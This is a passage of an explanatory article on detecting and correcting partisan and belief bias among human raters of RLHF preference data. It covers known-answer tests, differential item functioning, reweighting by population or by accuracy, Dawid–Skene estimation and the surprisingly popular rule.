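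The paper's headline figure, the 18.6% of reversed majority verdicts mentioned in the first section, is higher than its appendix supports. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half voted. The headline figure appears to add the results of these two opposite filters, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Similarly, the 13.2-point difference is between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by only about 6.6 points.

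The dataset also makes reversals unusually likely. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in ratings can change the majority.

The inconsistency measure also doesn't account for differences in severity between prompts on the same theme. A rater who gives a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 80 will have a higher variance than a rater who gives both 80. The measure may therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency, and the lower harm ratings of "inconsistent" raters aren't necessarily mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

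### Why a consistently mistaken rater passes

Suppose a rater is so confident of high inflation that their score gap is 3 in favor of the mortgage answer that assumes it. This rater chooses that answer about 95% of the time, and the chance of making the same choice twice is

0.953² + 0.047² ≈ 0.91

A rater who is equally confident of low inflation has a gap of −3 and is also consistent 91% of the time. A third rater, who considers both forecasts equally likely and has no preference between the answers, makes the same choice twice only 50% of the time. If inflation turns out to be low, a consistency filter will have kept a mistaken rater and removed one whose uncertainty was reasonable.

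Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in that a person who always applies an unusual interpretation of the instructions will pass. They also found that political leaning did not predict inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters should leave the balance between parties, and any party difference in beliefs, roughly unchanged.

Consistency checks are still a cheap way to find careless raters. The researchers suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project.

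### Audits of labeling conditions

Another approach is to examine raters' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people under sustained strain may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, the overall rate rises by 3 points. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, this produces a score gap of about 0.12.

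An audit would compare labels with the length of a rater's session, the time between judgments and the amount of distressing material in recent tasks. It would also look for sudden changes in many raters' labels after a new instruction or a change in vendor policy. The hypothesis becomes less likely if labels stay stable after auditors account for the topic, the model version and the instructions.

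The framework is still untested. Its planned pilot would measure the emotional style of answers from three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on 200 prompts. The pilot would not study raters, so a positive result would show that the measures can detect differences in style, but not that raters' working conditions caused them.

A developer could adapt this kind of audit to beliefs by checking existing labels for the partisan reversal described in the previous section. After the 2024 election, Democrats' and Republicans' choices should have moved in opposite directions on questions about inflation, but not on questions about recipes. The developer would need to know each rater's party, because the two shifts nearly cancel out. In a pool split evenly between the parties, the Michigan figures imply that the average inflation forecast would have fallen by only 0.4 points.

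Expressive responding could cause the same reversal, since it also depends on which party holds the presidency. The audit would also miss a mistaken belief that raters held both before and after the election.

### Pairs with known answers

A developer can test for belief bias more directly by mixing in pairs of answers that differ on a checkable fact. The pairs could use two misconceptions mentioned earlier, that the federal deficit rose under President Clinton, which favors Republicans, and that inflation rose under President Reagan, which favors Democrats. The false claim should favor Republicans in half of the pairs and Democrats in the other half. If it always favored Republicans, a partisan Republican would look ignorant and an equally partisan Democrat would look well informed.

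Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, used this balanced design with true and false claims about climate, energy, migration and crime. In half of the claims the correct judgment suited the political left, and in the other half it suited the right. Their measure of bias is

bias = z(share correct when the truth suits the right) − z(share correct when the truth suits the left)

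where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A rater who is correct on 80% of the claims whose truth suits the right, and 60% of the others, has a bias of 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. A rater who is correct on 70% of both kinds has a bias of 0. Both are right 70% of the time overall, so a test of general accuracy would not tell them apart.

In a sample of 446 people in Germany, left- and right-leaning participants both did relatively better when the truth suited their own side. The measure of this bias correlated only weakly with general accuracy (−0.16), so developers can't expect a general knowledge quiz to identify the biased raters.

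The test can compare groups more reliably than individuals. The 20-claim version had a reliability of 0.65 for bias and 0.23 for general accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Bias on climate claims correlated at 0.35 with bias on claims about migration and crime, so one explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. A developer concerned about bias on inflation would therefore need pairs about inflation or closely related subjects.

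A group's average bias is also hard to interpret by itself. On migration and crime, participants were correct on about 76% of the claims where the correct answer favored the political right and 52% of the others. Participants may have leaned right as a group, or the first set of claims may have been easier. Comparing raters on the same claims avoids this problem.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons for believing a false headline. A person may be poor at telling true from false, accept most claims, or more readily accept claims that suit their own side. In one of its studies, 274 Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines, and all three tendencies helped predict who believed the false ones.

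A rater's general readiness to accept claims should matter less in preference data, because the rater must choose one of two answers. But a tendency to favor claims that suit the rater's own side could still decide the choice. The researchers compared this tendency with 15 other measures, including personality traits and reflective thinking, and found no robust links across their two studies. A personality test would therefore be a poor substitute for the known-answer pairs.

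Most tests of this kind use hand-picked items. Stolp and colleagues chose claims partly because political orientation predicted who would judge them correctly. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, a 2023 study, used 16 headlines on which Democrats and Republicans had disagreed in a pretest. Such items can reveal bias efficiently, but they exaggerate how often it affects ordinary work.

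Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) argues in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* that researchers often choose their items arbitrarily. The study instead used 80 items drawn at random from a large collection of news and fact-checks. On these items, conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true from false, but they were less affected by whether the news suited their side. A developer could use hand-picked pairs to find a bias and a random sample of real prompts to estimate how much it matters.

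### Do equally accurate groups differ on particular pairs?

Two groups of raters may differ on a pair because one group is less accurate in general. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, another study from 2023, found that Democrats judged its headlines more accurately. A developer who compared the parties' raw results on one pair about inflation could mistake a general difference like this for a specific belief about inflation.

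Educational testers address this problem by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly because they belong to different groups. The term dates from the 1970s, according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), and test designers still use this method to find questions they should examine or remove.

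Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, give the standard equation. For one known-answer pair, it is

log-odds of choosing the correct answer = β₀ + β₁X + β₂G + β₃XG

X is the rater's score on the other known-answer pairs, and G is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. If β₂ and β₃ are both 0, raters with equal scores do equally well on this pair whatever their party. If only β₃ is 0, the party difference in log-odds is the same at every score. If β₃ is not 0, the difference varies with the score.

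Suppose β₂ is −0.85 and β₃ is 0 for a pair about last year's inflation. At a general score where 70% of Democrats choose the correct answer, their log-odds of choosing it are 0.85. Republicans with the same score have log-odds of 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, so 50% of them choose it.

*A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning* describes the usual test, which fits the equation first with only X, then with G added, and finally with XG added as well. If an added term raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 1.92, the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level.

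The result depends on how the developer calculates X. If most of the other pairs contain false claims that suit Republicans, partisan errors will lower Republicans' general scores, and the equation will count part of the bias as low ability. Balancing the pairs between claims that suit each party reduces this problem.

Matching raters on a single total score can also produce false alarms. Suppose Republicans in the pool know more about economics and Democrats know more about medicine, but their total scores are the same. An economics pair will seem to favor Republicans even if nobody is biased. Chen and Jin simulated tests of two abilities with 250 to 1,000 people in each group. When the groups differed in one ability, matching people on their total score flagged fair questions too often, and larger samples made this worse. Matching them on a separate score for each ability kept false alarms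 under control.

Some statistical models estimate each rater's ability from patterns in the labels, without known answers. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) warns that the estimates for raters with valid minority views can be biased. If most raters in a pool share a mistaken belief, such a model could rate the well-informed minority as less able.

Detecting differential item functioning doesn't show what caused it. Republicans and Democrats might have different beliefs about inflation, or they might interpret the instructions differently. For example, one rater might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Differences in interpretation between the groups violate measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same thing in every group.

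Such failures are common in surveys. In a 2021 test of psychological scales, *Registered Report* found that 50% of items in the US data and 37% in the Dutch data functioned differently depending on respondents' political ideology. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that response patterns on hate speech questions varied with raters' age and personality. Interviews could help distinguish raters who read the instructions differently from those who hold different beliefs.

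If both parties hold the same mistaken belief, the regression will show no difference between them, so the developer also has to check the share of correct answers in each group.

### How many judgments does the test need?

Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference between one group that chooses the correct answer 80% of the time and another that does so 70% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments needed from each group is

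n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

In this formula, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. The second bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance.

These could be single judgments from 290 raters in each group. If each rater gives many judgments, the developer needs more of them, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The required total grows by the design effect, a standard correction that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies to workers who share the same conditions:

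design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's judgments. If each rater judges 20 pairs and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the developer needs about 840 judgments per group, or 42–43 raters. With the same ρ, the developer would need at least 29 raters per group however many pairs each one judged. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the developer would have to estimate ρ from the data.

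Testing each pair separately takes more raters, because a rater's judgments of other pairs no longer count toward the 290 needed. With 20 tests at the 5% level, at least one false alarm would be likely. A threshold of 0.25% per test would limit that risk but would require about 550 raters per group.

### Asking raters what they believe

Known-answer pairs can't show how raters judge forecasts. A developer can instead follow Manski's advice and ask raters for their expectations as probabilities, such as the chance that prices will rise by more than 4% over the next year. The developer would store each answer with the date and a pseudonymous rater ID, then match it to the rater's later choices.

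Demographic questions would be a poor way to detect belief bias. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The figures could differ for ratings of economic advice.

Once enough raters have labeled the pairs, a regression can relate their choices to their beliefs:

log-odds of choosing the high-inflation answer = a + b × belief + c × party + u

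Belief is the rater's stated chance of high inflation, and u is each rater's general tendency to choose such answers. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) used a similar method, with a separate term for each rater, to relate raters' attitudes to their toxicity ratings.

If b is 2, raising a rater's stated chance of high inflation from 20% to 70% raises the log-odds of choosing the high-inflation answer by 1. A rater who would have chosen it 50% of the time would now choose it 73% of the time. Because the model includes party, b reflects differences between raters in the same party. If c is large without the belief term and shrinks when the developer adds it, different beliefs may explain much of the gap between the parties.

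The regression does not prove that beliefs cause the choices. People who expect high inflation may also be more cautious with money, and so would prefer a fixed mortgage rate whatever inflation they expected. Careless or expressive replies usually make b too small, and because party predicts belief, the party term then absorbs part of the effect.

The developer can score forecasts once the outcome is known, which isn't possible for many other beliefs. A simple score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Suppose raters estimate the chance that inflation will exceed 4%, and it stays below. A rater who said 70% scores 0.49, and one who said 20% scores 0.04. The developer could then check whether poorly calibrated raters had favored particular answers.

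One year's inflation is weak evidence of who forecasts well. An oil shock could make hundreds of careful raters wrong at once, and all their errors would come from that single event. A fair comparison needs forecasts of many outcomes over several years. By then the model will already be in use, so the scores can help more with the next dataset than with the current one.

### Giving some raters evidence

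The strongest method is the randomized test outlined in the previous section, in which only half of the raters read relevant evidence before labeling.

Combined with belief questions, this test can estimate how strongly choices depend on beliefs. Suppose the average stated chance of high inflation is 60% without the evidence and 40% with it, and the share choosing the high-inflation answer is 65% without and 55% with. Then

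effect of belief on choice = (65 − 55) / (60 − 40) = 0.5

Each percentage-point fall in the stated chance of high inflation lowers the share of raters choosing the high-inflation answer by half a percentage point. A similar estimate from the regression on beliefs would strengthen the case that raters' forecasts affect their labels.

The calculation works only if the evidence changes beliefs substantially. If the stated chance falls by just 2 points, a random 3-point difference in labels would produce an estimate of 1.5. If neither beliefs nor labels change, the labels may still depend on the belief.

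The calculation also assumes that the evidence affects raters' choices only by changing the belief in question. Raters might instead defer to an official source, or guess that the developer wants answers that match the evidence. To test for deference, the developer could give one group a figure with its official source, another the same figure without a source, and a third an unrelated text from the same source. If the figure changes choices only when it comes with the source, raters are probably deferring to the source.

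That may be reasonable when the source is reliable, but trust can differ by party. Republicans trusted the Federal Reserve less than Democrats did in early 2025, so a document from the Fed might have changed Democrats' labels more, even if both parties' labels depended equally on their forecasts. If raters read the document as a separate task some days before labeling, it would be harder for them to guess what the developer wants.

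The choice of evidence can also bias the labels. For example, a document could accurately report either last year's inflation or the total rise in prices over four years, but the second figure would probably lead more raters to expect high inflation. The developer could have people with opposing views agree on the evidence in advance, or compare the effects of several accurate documents. If the developer only wants to detect bias, they can keep the informed raters' labels out of the training data.

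### Privacy and partisan answers

Several of these methods require knowing the rater's political party, which many people would not want to tell a company that pays them. Workers may worry that the wrong answer will lose them future tasks, and some will refuse to answer or lie. European Union law treats political opinions as a special category of personal data and restricts their use. A developer could instead ask only about inflation, which is less sensitive and closer to the belief that matters, but then it could not control for party.

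A developer can also use information that raters have already given to a recruitment platform. Hubeny and colleagues selected Democrats and Republicans with a filter on Prolific. They asked about party again after the headlines, and only five of the 279 people who passed the attention check gave an answer that didn't match their earlier one. A vendor could keep the party records and give the developer only group results, as long as the groups are large enough that no one can be identified.

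Questions about politics may also remind raters which side they are on and prompt partisan answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of hate speech labeling, the control group discloses its identity only after labeling, so the questions cannot influence the labels. Questions about party can also be asked after labeling. Belief questions are harder to postpone, because reading the answers they rate may change raters' forecasts.

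A developer could check whether the belief questions affect the labels by randomly assigning half the raters to give their forecasts before labeling and the other half to give them afterward. If the two groups choose differently, the questions have probably influenced the choices. Asking for forecasts in a separate session several days earlier would weaken that influence, although some raters might change their minds before labeling.

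## Does reweighting raters remove the bias?

Reweighting counts some raters' judgments more than others'. If a developer weights raters to match population shares, the labels reflect what the population believes, including its mistakes. Weighting raters by accuracy can remove mistakes, but only if the developer can find out which raters are accurate on the question at hand.

### Matching the population

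Survey researchers use post-stratification when some groups are over- or underrepresented in their sample. They divide people into groups and give each person the weight

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

*KorNAT* (2024) tests how well language models match Korean social values and common knowledge. People aged 60 and over made up only 11.47% of respondents to the survey behind it, compared with 19.96% of Korea's population. If the survey were weighted by age alone, each of their responses would count 19.96/11.47 = 1.74 times. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the same formula to raters, then copies their labels according to the weights so that the dataset has the population's proportions.

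In the earlier inflation example, 70% of the pool chose the false 6% figure 80% of the time, and the other 30% chose it 30% of the time. The pooled rate was 65%. Suppose the two groups are equally common in the population. Raters in the first group then get a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and those in the second get 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. The pooled rate becomes

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Reweighting shrinks the score gap in favor of the false answer from 0.62 to 0.20, but most labels still favor that answer. The gap would disappear only if the first group made up 40% of the population. If that group made up 90%, reweighting would raise the pooled share of labels favoring the false answer to 75%.

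Non-negative group weights cannot bring the rate below 30%, because the result is always a weighted average of 80% and 30%. Ignoring the first group completely would still leave the second group's errors.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that standard preference modeling treats each label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. An unrepresentative pool of raters violates that assumption, but reweighting them by post-stratification can correct for this. The reward model then learns what a typical member of the public would choose, which is the false answer if most of the public believes it.

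Weighting groups of raters can cancel errors that run in opposite directions. If well-informed raters would choose an answer 50% of the time, and one group chooses it 70% of the time and another 30%, weighting the two groups equally gives the right rate. But weighting them by their share of the population would produce that mix only by luck, and a developer would already have to know the well-informed rate to recognize that the mix was right.

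### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a pool less informative, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates the loss:

effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

With 70 raters weighted at 0.71 and 30 at 1.67, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 119. The 100 raters therefore give the same precision as 100²/119 ≈ 84 equally weighted raters, so the margin of error grows by about 9%.

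The loss is much larger when one group has few raters. If only 5 of the 100 raters came from the second group, each would need a weight of 10, so five people's judgments, quirks included, would determine half of the result. The whole pool would be only as informative as about 19 equally weighted raters.

### A lottery for raters

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this method to the PRISM dataset in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their pool was the 1,394 participants who had supplied usable comparisons.

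The panels were meant to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share had to be within 10% of its target, so a category with a target of 20% could make up 18% to 22% of the panel. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

Many different panels of 145 raters meet the quotas, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN gives each panel a probability of selection. It maximizes the lowest chance any rater has of being selected, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with the same seven traits have the same chance.

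The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept all the raters but weighted each by π, that rater's chance of selection. The soft objective is

training loss = Σ (πᵢ × average loss on rater i's comparisons) / Σ πᵢ

The loss measures how poorly the model fits a rater's choices. Averaging each rater's losses before combining them across raters keeps someone who judged 100 pairs from outweighing someone who judged 10. A rater with a 40% chance of selection counts four times as much as one with a 10% chance.

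Sana and colleagues prove that the soft objective equals the hard panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 145, the panel's size. Every possible panel meets the quotas, so the weighted pool meets them too.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization on four versions of the data and compared the four resulting models with the base model. They evaluated the models against a constitution of 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. In the table, a model gets 4 points for first place in a ranking and 0 for last.

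| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard-panel model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the soft-panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. The order was the same with two smaller Llama models.

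Better representation cannot explain the whole ranking. The hard and soft panels are meant to represent the same population, yet the hard panel did much better. Repetition may be one reason, because all the models trained for the same number of steps, which meant about 20 passes through the hard panel's comparisons but only two through the full dataset. The researchers retrained the hard-panel and US-subset models for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as the other two models' had. The ranking stayed the same, but the hard-panel model still made about 12 passes through its data.

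None of the five models was trained on 145 raters drawn at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using a small dataset. Sana and colleagues also trained on only one hard panel, so the result may partly reflect those particular people. The soft panel's small lead may not come from demographic weights at all, because its objective also removed the extra influence that prolific raters had in the unweighted training.

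The quotas did not include political party. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US sample, so a retired British rater could help fill the quota for older Americans. Models were judged on how well they followed principles that a representative panel had written. Nobody checked the models' answers for factual accuracy, so a model could rank first while repeating a popular mistake about inflation.

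### Demographic weights are weak proxies for beliefs

A developer who wants to balance a rater pool by party but has no party records must infer party from other traits. When the Bank of Canada researchers did this, their labels were right 56.7% of the time for 2004 to 2020. In 2024, the actual share of Democrats differed by only 21 percentage points between the two labeled groups. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from one label to the other would therefore change the pool's actual share of Democrats by only 0.21 × 20 = 4.2 points.

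If the two groups in the inflation example were political parties, weights based on such labels would lower the pooled rate from 65% to about 63%, while weights based on actual party would lower it to 55%. The label-based weights would reduce precision nearly as much as the actual-party weights but achieve only a fifth of the correction.

Even with accurate party records, weighting raters by party would leave most of the disagreement unaddressed, since the same researchers found that party usually explains no more than 10% of the differences in economic expectations. In the inflation example, the first group chooses correctly 20% of the time, and the second chooses incorrectly 30% of the time. A group weight treats all members of a group alike, so it cannot separate the well-informed members of either group from the rest.

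Instead of using proxies, a developer could ask raters which inflation figure they believe and weight them to match the share of the population that believes each figure. The labels would then reproduce the public's mistake more accurately. To get below 30%, the developer would need to weight each rater by whether they are right.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

The known-answer pairs that a developer uses to detect bias can also supply weights. If raters make independent errors and neither answer is more likely to be correct at the outset, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability a is

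weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets 0. The 90% rater outvotes two 70% raters who both disagree with them. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, because their choice is evidence for the other answer. A negative weight makes sense only on questions similar to the ones the rater got wrong.

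Short tests measure accuracy poorly. A rater who guesses on 20 pairs has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right and so appearing at least 70% accurate. A developer with few known answers could reduce this error by pulling each rater's estimated accuracy toward the pool's average.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, which can contain measurement errors.

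The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. Fitting the model starts with guesses about the correct answers, often the majority's choices. The first step estimates each rater's error rates as if these guesses were correct. The second uses the error rates and Bayes' rule to update the probability that each answer is correct. The two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

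The method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which Dawid–Skene recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. Each simulated vote was independent and matched the true label with a probability equal to that rater's accuracy. Without adversarial raters, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

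The model used to reweight raters assumes that their answers are independent given the correct answer, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Belief bias breaks this assumption because raters who share a mistaken belief make the same errors. The model then treats their agreement as a sign of skill.

For example, suppose five raters answer ten true-or-false questions about the economy. Three of them get the same eight questions wrong because they share a mistaken belief, while the other two raters get all ten right. A simple version of the method, with one accuracy figure per rater, starts from the majority's answers, so it estimates that the three mistaken raters are 100% accurate and the two correct ones 20% accurate. Updating the answers with these figures changes nothing, so the calculation stops with eight wrong answers.

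The correct raters now have a weight of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.4, so their dissent counts as further evidence for the wrong answers. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) describes how related algorithms have a similar problem, in which voters who shared the majority's first mistake get a higher reliability score in the next round.

The starting guess is not the only problem, because the mistaken explanation also fits the votes better. It needs two raters to be wrong together on eight questions, while the true explanation needs three. The votes are about 150 times as probable under the mistaken explanation:

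(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / (0.8²⁴ × 0.2⁶) ≈ 150

With 20 questions in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 22,000. Adding 90 questions that everyone answers correctly would raise the two correct raters' estimated accuracy to 92%, but they would still lose on the eight disputed questions.

The votes also fit a third explanation exactly as well as the mistaken one, namely that the majority is wrong on all ten questions and the other two raters are right on eight. Hanada and Futami (2026) note in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that reversing every true label in such a model leaves the observed votes unchanged. Researchers have to rule out the reversed version with an assumption, for example that a particular rater is more likely to say "true" when the answer is true than when it is false.

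Assuming that raters are right more than half the time on average does not solve the problem either. *Snorkel* (2017) applies a guarantee to the Dawid–Skene model, on the condition that average accuracy is above 50%. The five raters meet this condition, with an average of 52%, but their errors are not independent.

Known answers can help the calculation reach the correct solution. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labeled examples to set the starting error rates of two language models that classified code comments. In the five-rater case, known answers on the disputed subject would start the three mistaken raters at about 20% accuracy and the other two near 100%, and the calculation would keep giving the minority's correct answer. If the known answers were to easy questions instead, all five raters would look equally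 reliable, and the calculation would again give the majority's wrong answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

People who know an uncommon fact often realize that most others don't know it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this to identify when a minority is right without already knowing the correct answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

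Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is the state's best-known city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg can guess how most others will vote. Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Prelec and colleagues built an idealized model of how people answer whether each city is its state's capital, in which they reason perfectly from what they know. The table shows the model's results, with average predictions calculated from its assumptions.

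| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only these can get both right. But the vote shares people predicted differ. "Yes" is less popular than predicted for Philadelphia and more popular than predicted for Columbia, so the rule selects the correct answer to both.

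The rule could also work in the inflation example, where 65% of raters chose the false figure. Suppose those raters expect 80% of others to agree with them, while those who chose the official figure expect 60% to choose the false one. The average predicted share for the false figure is then 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 60% = 73%. Its actual share is only 65%, so the rule selects the official figure.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The general-knowledge study was the only one with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who are probably most like hired raters. Their average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, which gave the rule little chance to overturn a majority.

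The gains are smaller for forecasts. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the rule on games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
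| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly enthusiasts | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule's largest gain was 3.5 of 110 races, among top scorers on the politics quiz. It did worse than majority voting among self-described experts. A developer using it for forecasts would therefore still need a knowledge test, which again requires known answers.

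### When the surprisingly popular rule fails

The rule depends on how well people predict one another. *Whose data can we trust* notes that such predictions are only as valuable as they are accurate, and on political subjects they can be badly wrong. Participants in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) overestimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on every question. Kamdar and colleagues found that people similarly exaggerate the party gap in inflation forecasts.

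If raters exaggerate how differently the two groups choose, their exaggeration can decide the outcome regardless of which answer is correct. In the inflation example, the group that makes up 70% of the pool chose the 6% figure 80% of the time, and the other group chose it 30% of the time. If all raters know the group sizes but believe these rates are 95% and 15%, they will predict that the 6% figure gets 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 15% = 71% of the choices. It actually gets 65%, which is less than predicted, so the rule rejects it even if it is correct. In an evenly split pool, the two exaggerations would cancel out, since the predicted and actual shares would both be 55%.

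Shared evidence can also be misleading. Prelec and colleagues say that the rule finds the best answer given what respondents know, which may not be the true one. If the raters have no information about a coming oil shock, their predictions of one another's answers can't reveal it.

Partisans could manipulate the result too. If everyone who chose the 6% figure predicted that nobody else would, the average prediction for that answer would fall to 21%, and it would win easily. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the original rule as one for people who do not answer strategically. For controversial subjects, Prelec and colleagues suggest combining it with payments that reward honest answers.

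For preference data, the rule would also require several raters to judge the same pair and answer an extra question each time. When there are many options to rank, *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reduces this work by asking people to rank only some of them and predict only part of the result.

### Who chooses the known answers?

Weighting raters by accuracy gives influence to whoever writes the test that measures it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) says that when developers check raters against the developers' own answers, they are using raters to extend their own judgment. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". If the researchers had shared a mistaken belief, this filter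 would have favored raters who held it too.

A test can also be unfair even if its answer key is entirely correct. For example, two raters might have equal and opposite biases. The left-leaning rater is right on 80% of questions where the correct answer favors the left and 60% of those where it favors the right, and the reverse is true of the right-leaning rater. On a balanced test, both score 70% and get a weight of 0.85. If the correct answer favors the left on 15 of 20 questions, the left-leaning rater can expect to score 75% and the right-leaning rater 65%. At those scores, their weights are 1.10 and 0.62, so the left-leaning rater counts nearly twice as much.

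Professional fact-checkers are an obvious source of answers, but critics accuse them of a liberal bias. *Mapping the Risk of Spreading Fake-News via Wisdom-of-the-Crowd & MrP* therefore proposes rating the accuracy of tweets by a representative public consensus. That replaces the fact-checkers' possible bias with whatever mistakes the public shares. For questions about inflation, published statistics are a better standard than either. A developer could also balance the questions politically and publish them with their answers.

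### When representative weights are the right choice

Many rating tasks have no correct answer apart from what people think. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. The standard is the community's view, so a pool dominated by young graduates gives a biased estimate, and post-stratification is a suitable correction. Weighting raters by accuracy would do harm, because if most raters found a phrase acceptable and a minority found it offensive, Dawid–Skene would treat the minority as unreliable for holding different values.

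Coyne also argues that a representative panel can have a kind of democratic authority that a group of experts lacks. On political questions where reasonable people disagree, the panel's role is to make a legitimate decision, much as a legislature does. He would even let such a panel decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, although the result is a fact. When the question is whether a medication dose is correct, he recommends treating raters as sources of evidence and choosing them for their knowledge.

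Developers can weight raters representatively without averaging everyone's values together. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to fit a small set of reward functions and give each rater their own mixture of them, so that a developer can assemble a "jury" of different raters' reward models. But each mixture would still reflect the rater's factual mistakes as well as their values, unless the labels separated the two.

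If one set of weights is used for everything, weighting raters by accuracy also affects judgments of tone and style. For example, if raters with a degree do better on known-answer questions, their tastes will get more influence too. Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate judgments, each with its own raters, instructions and checks.

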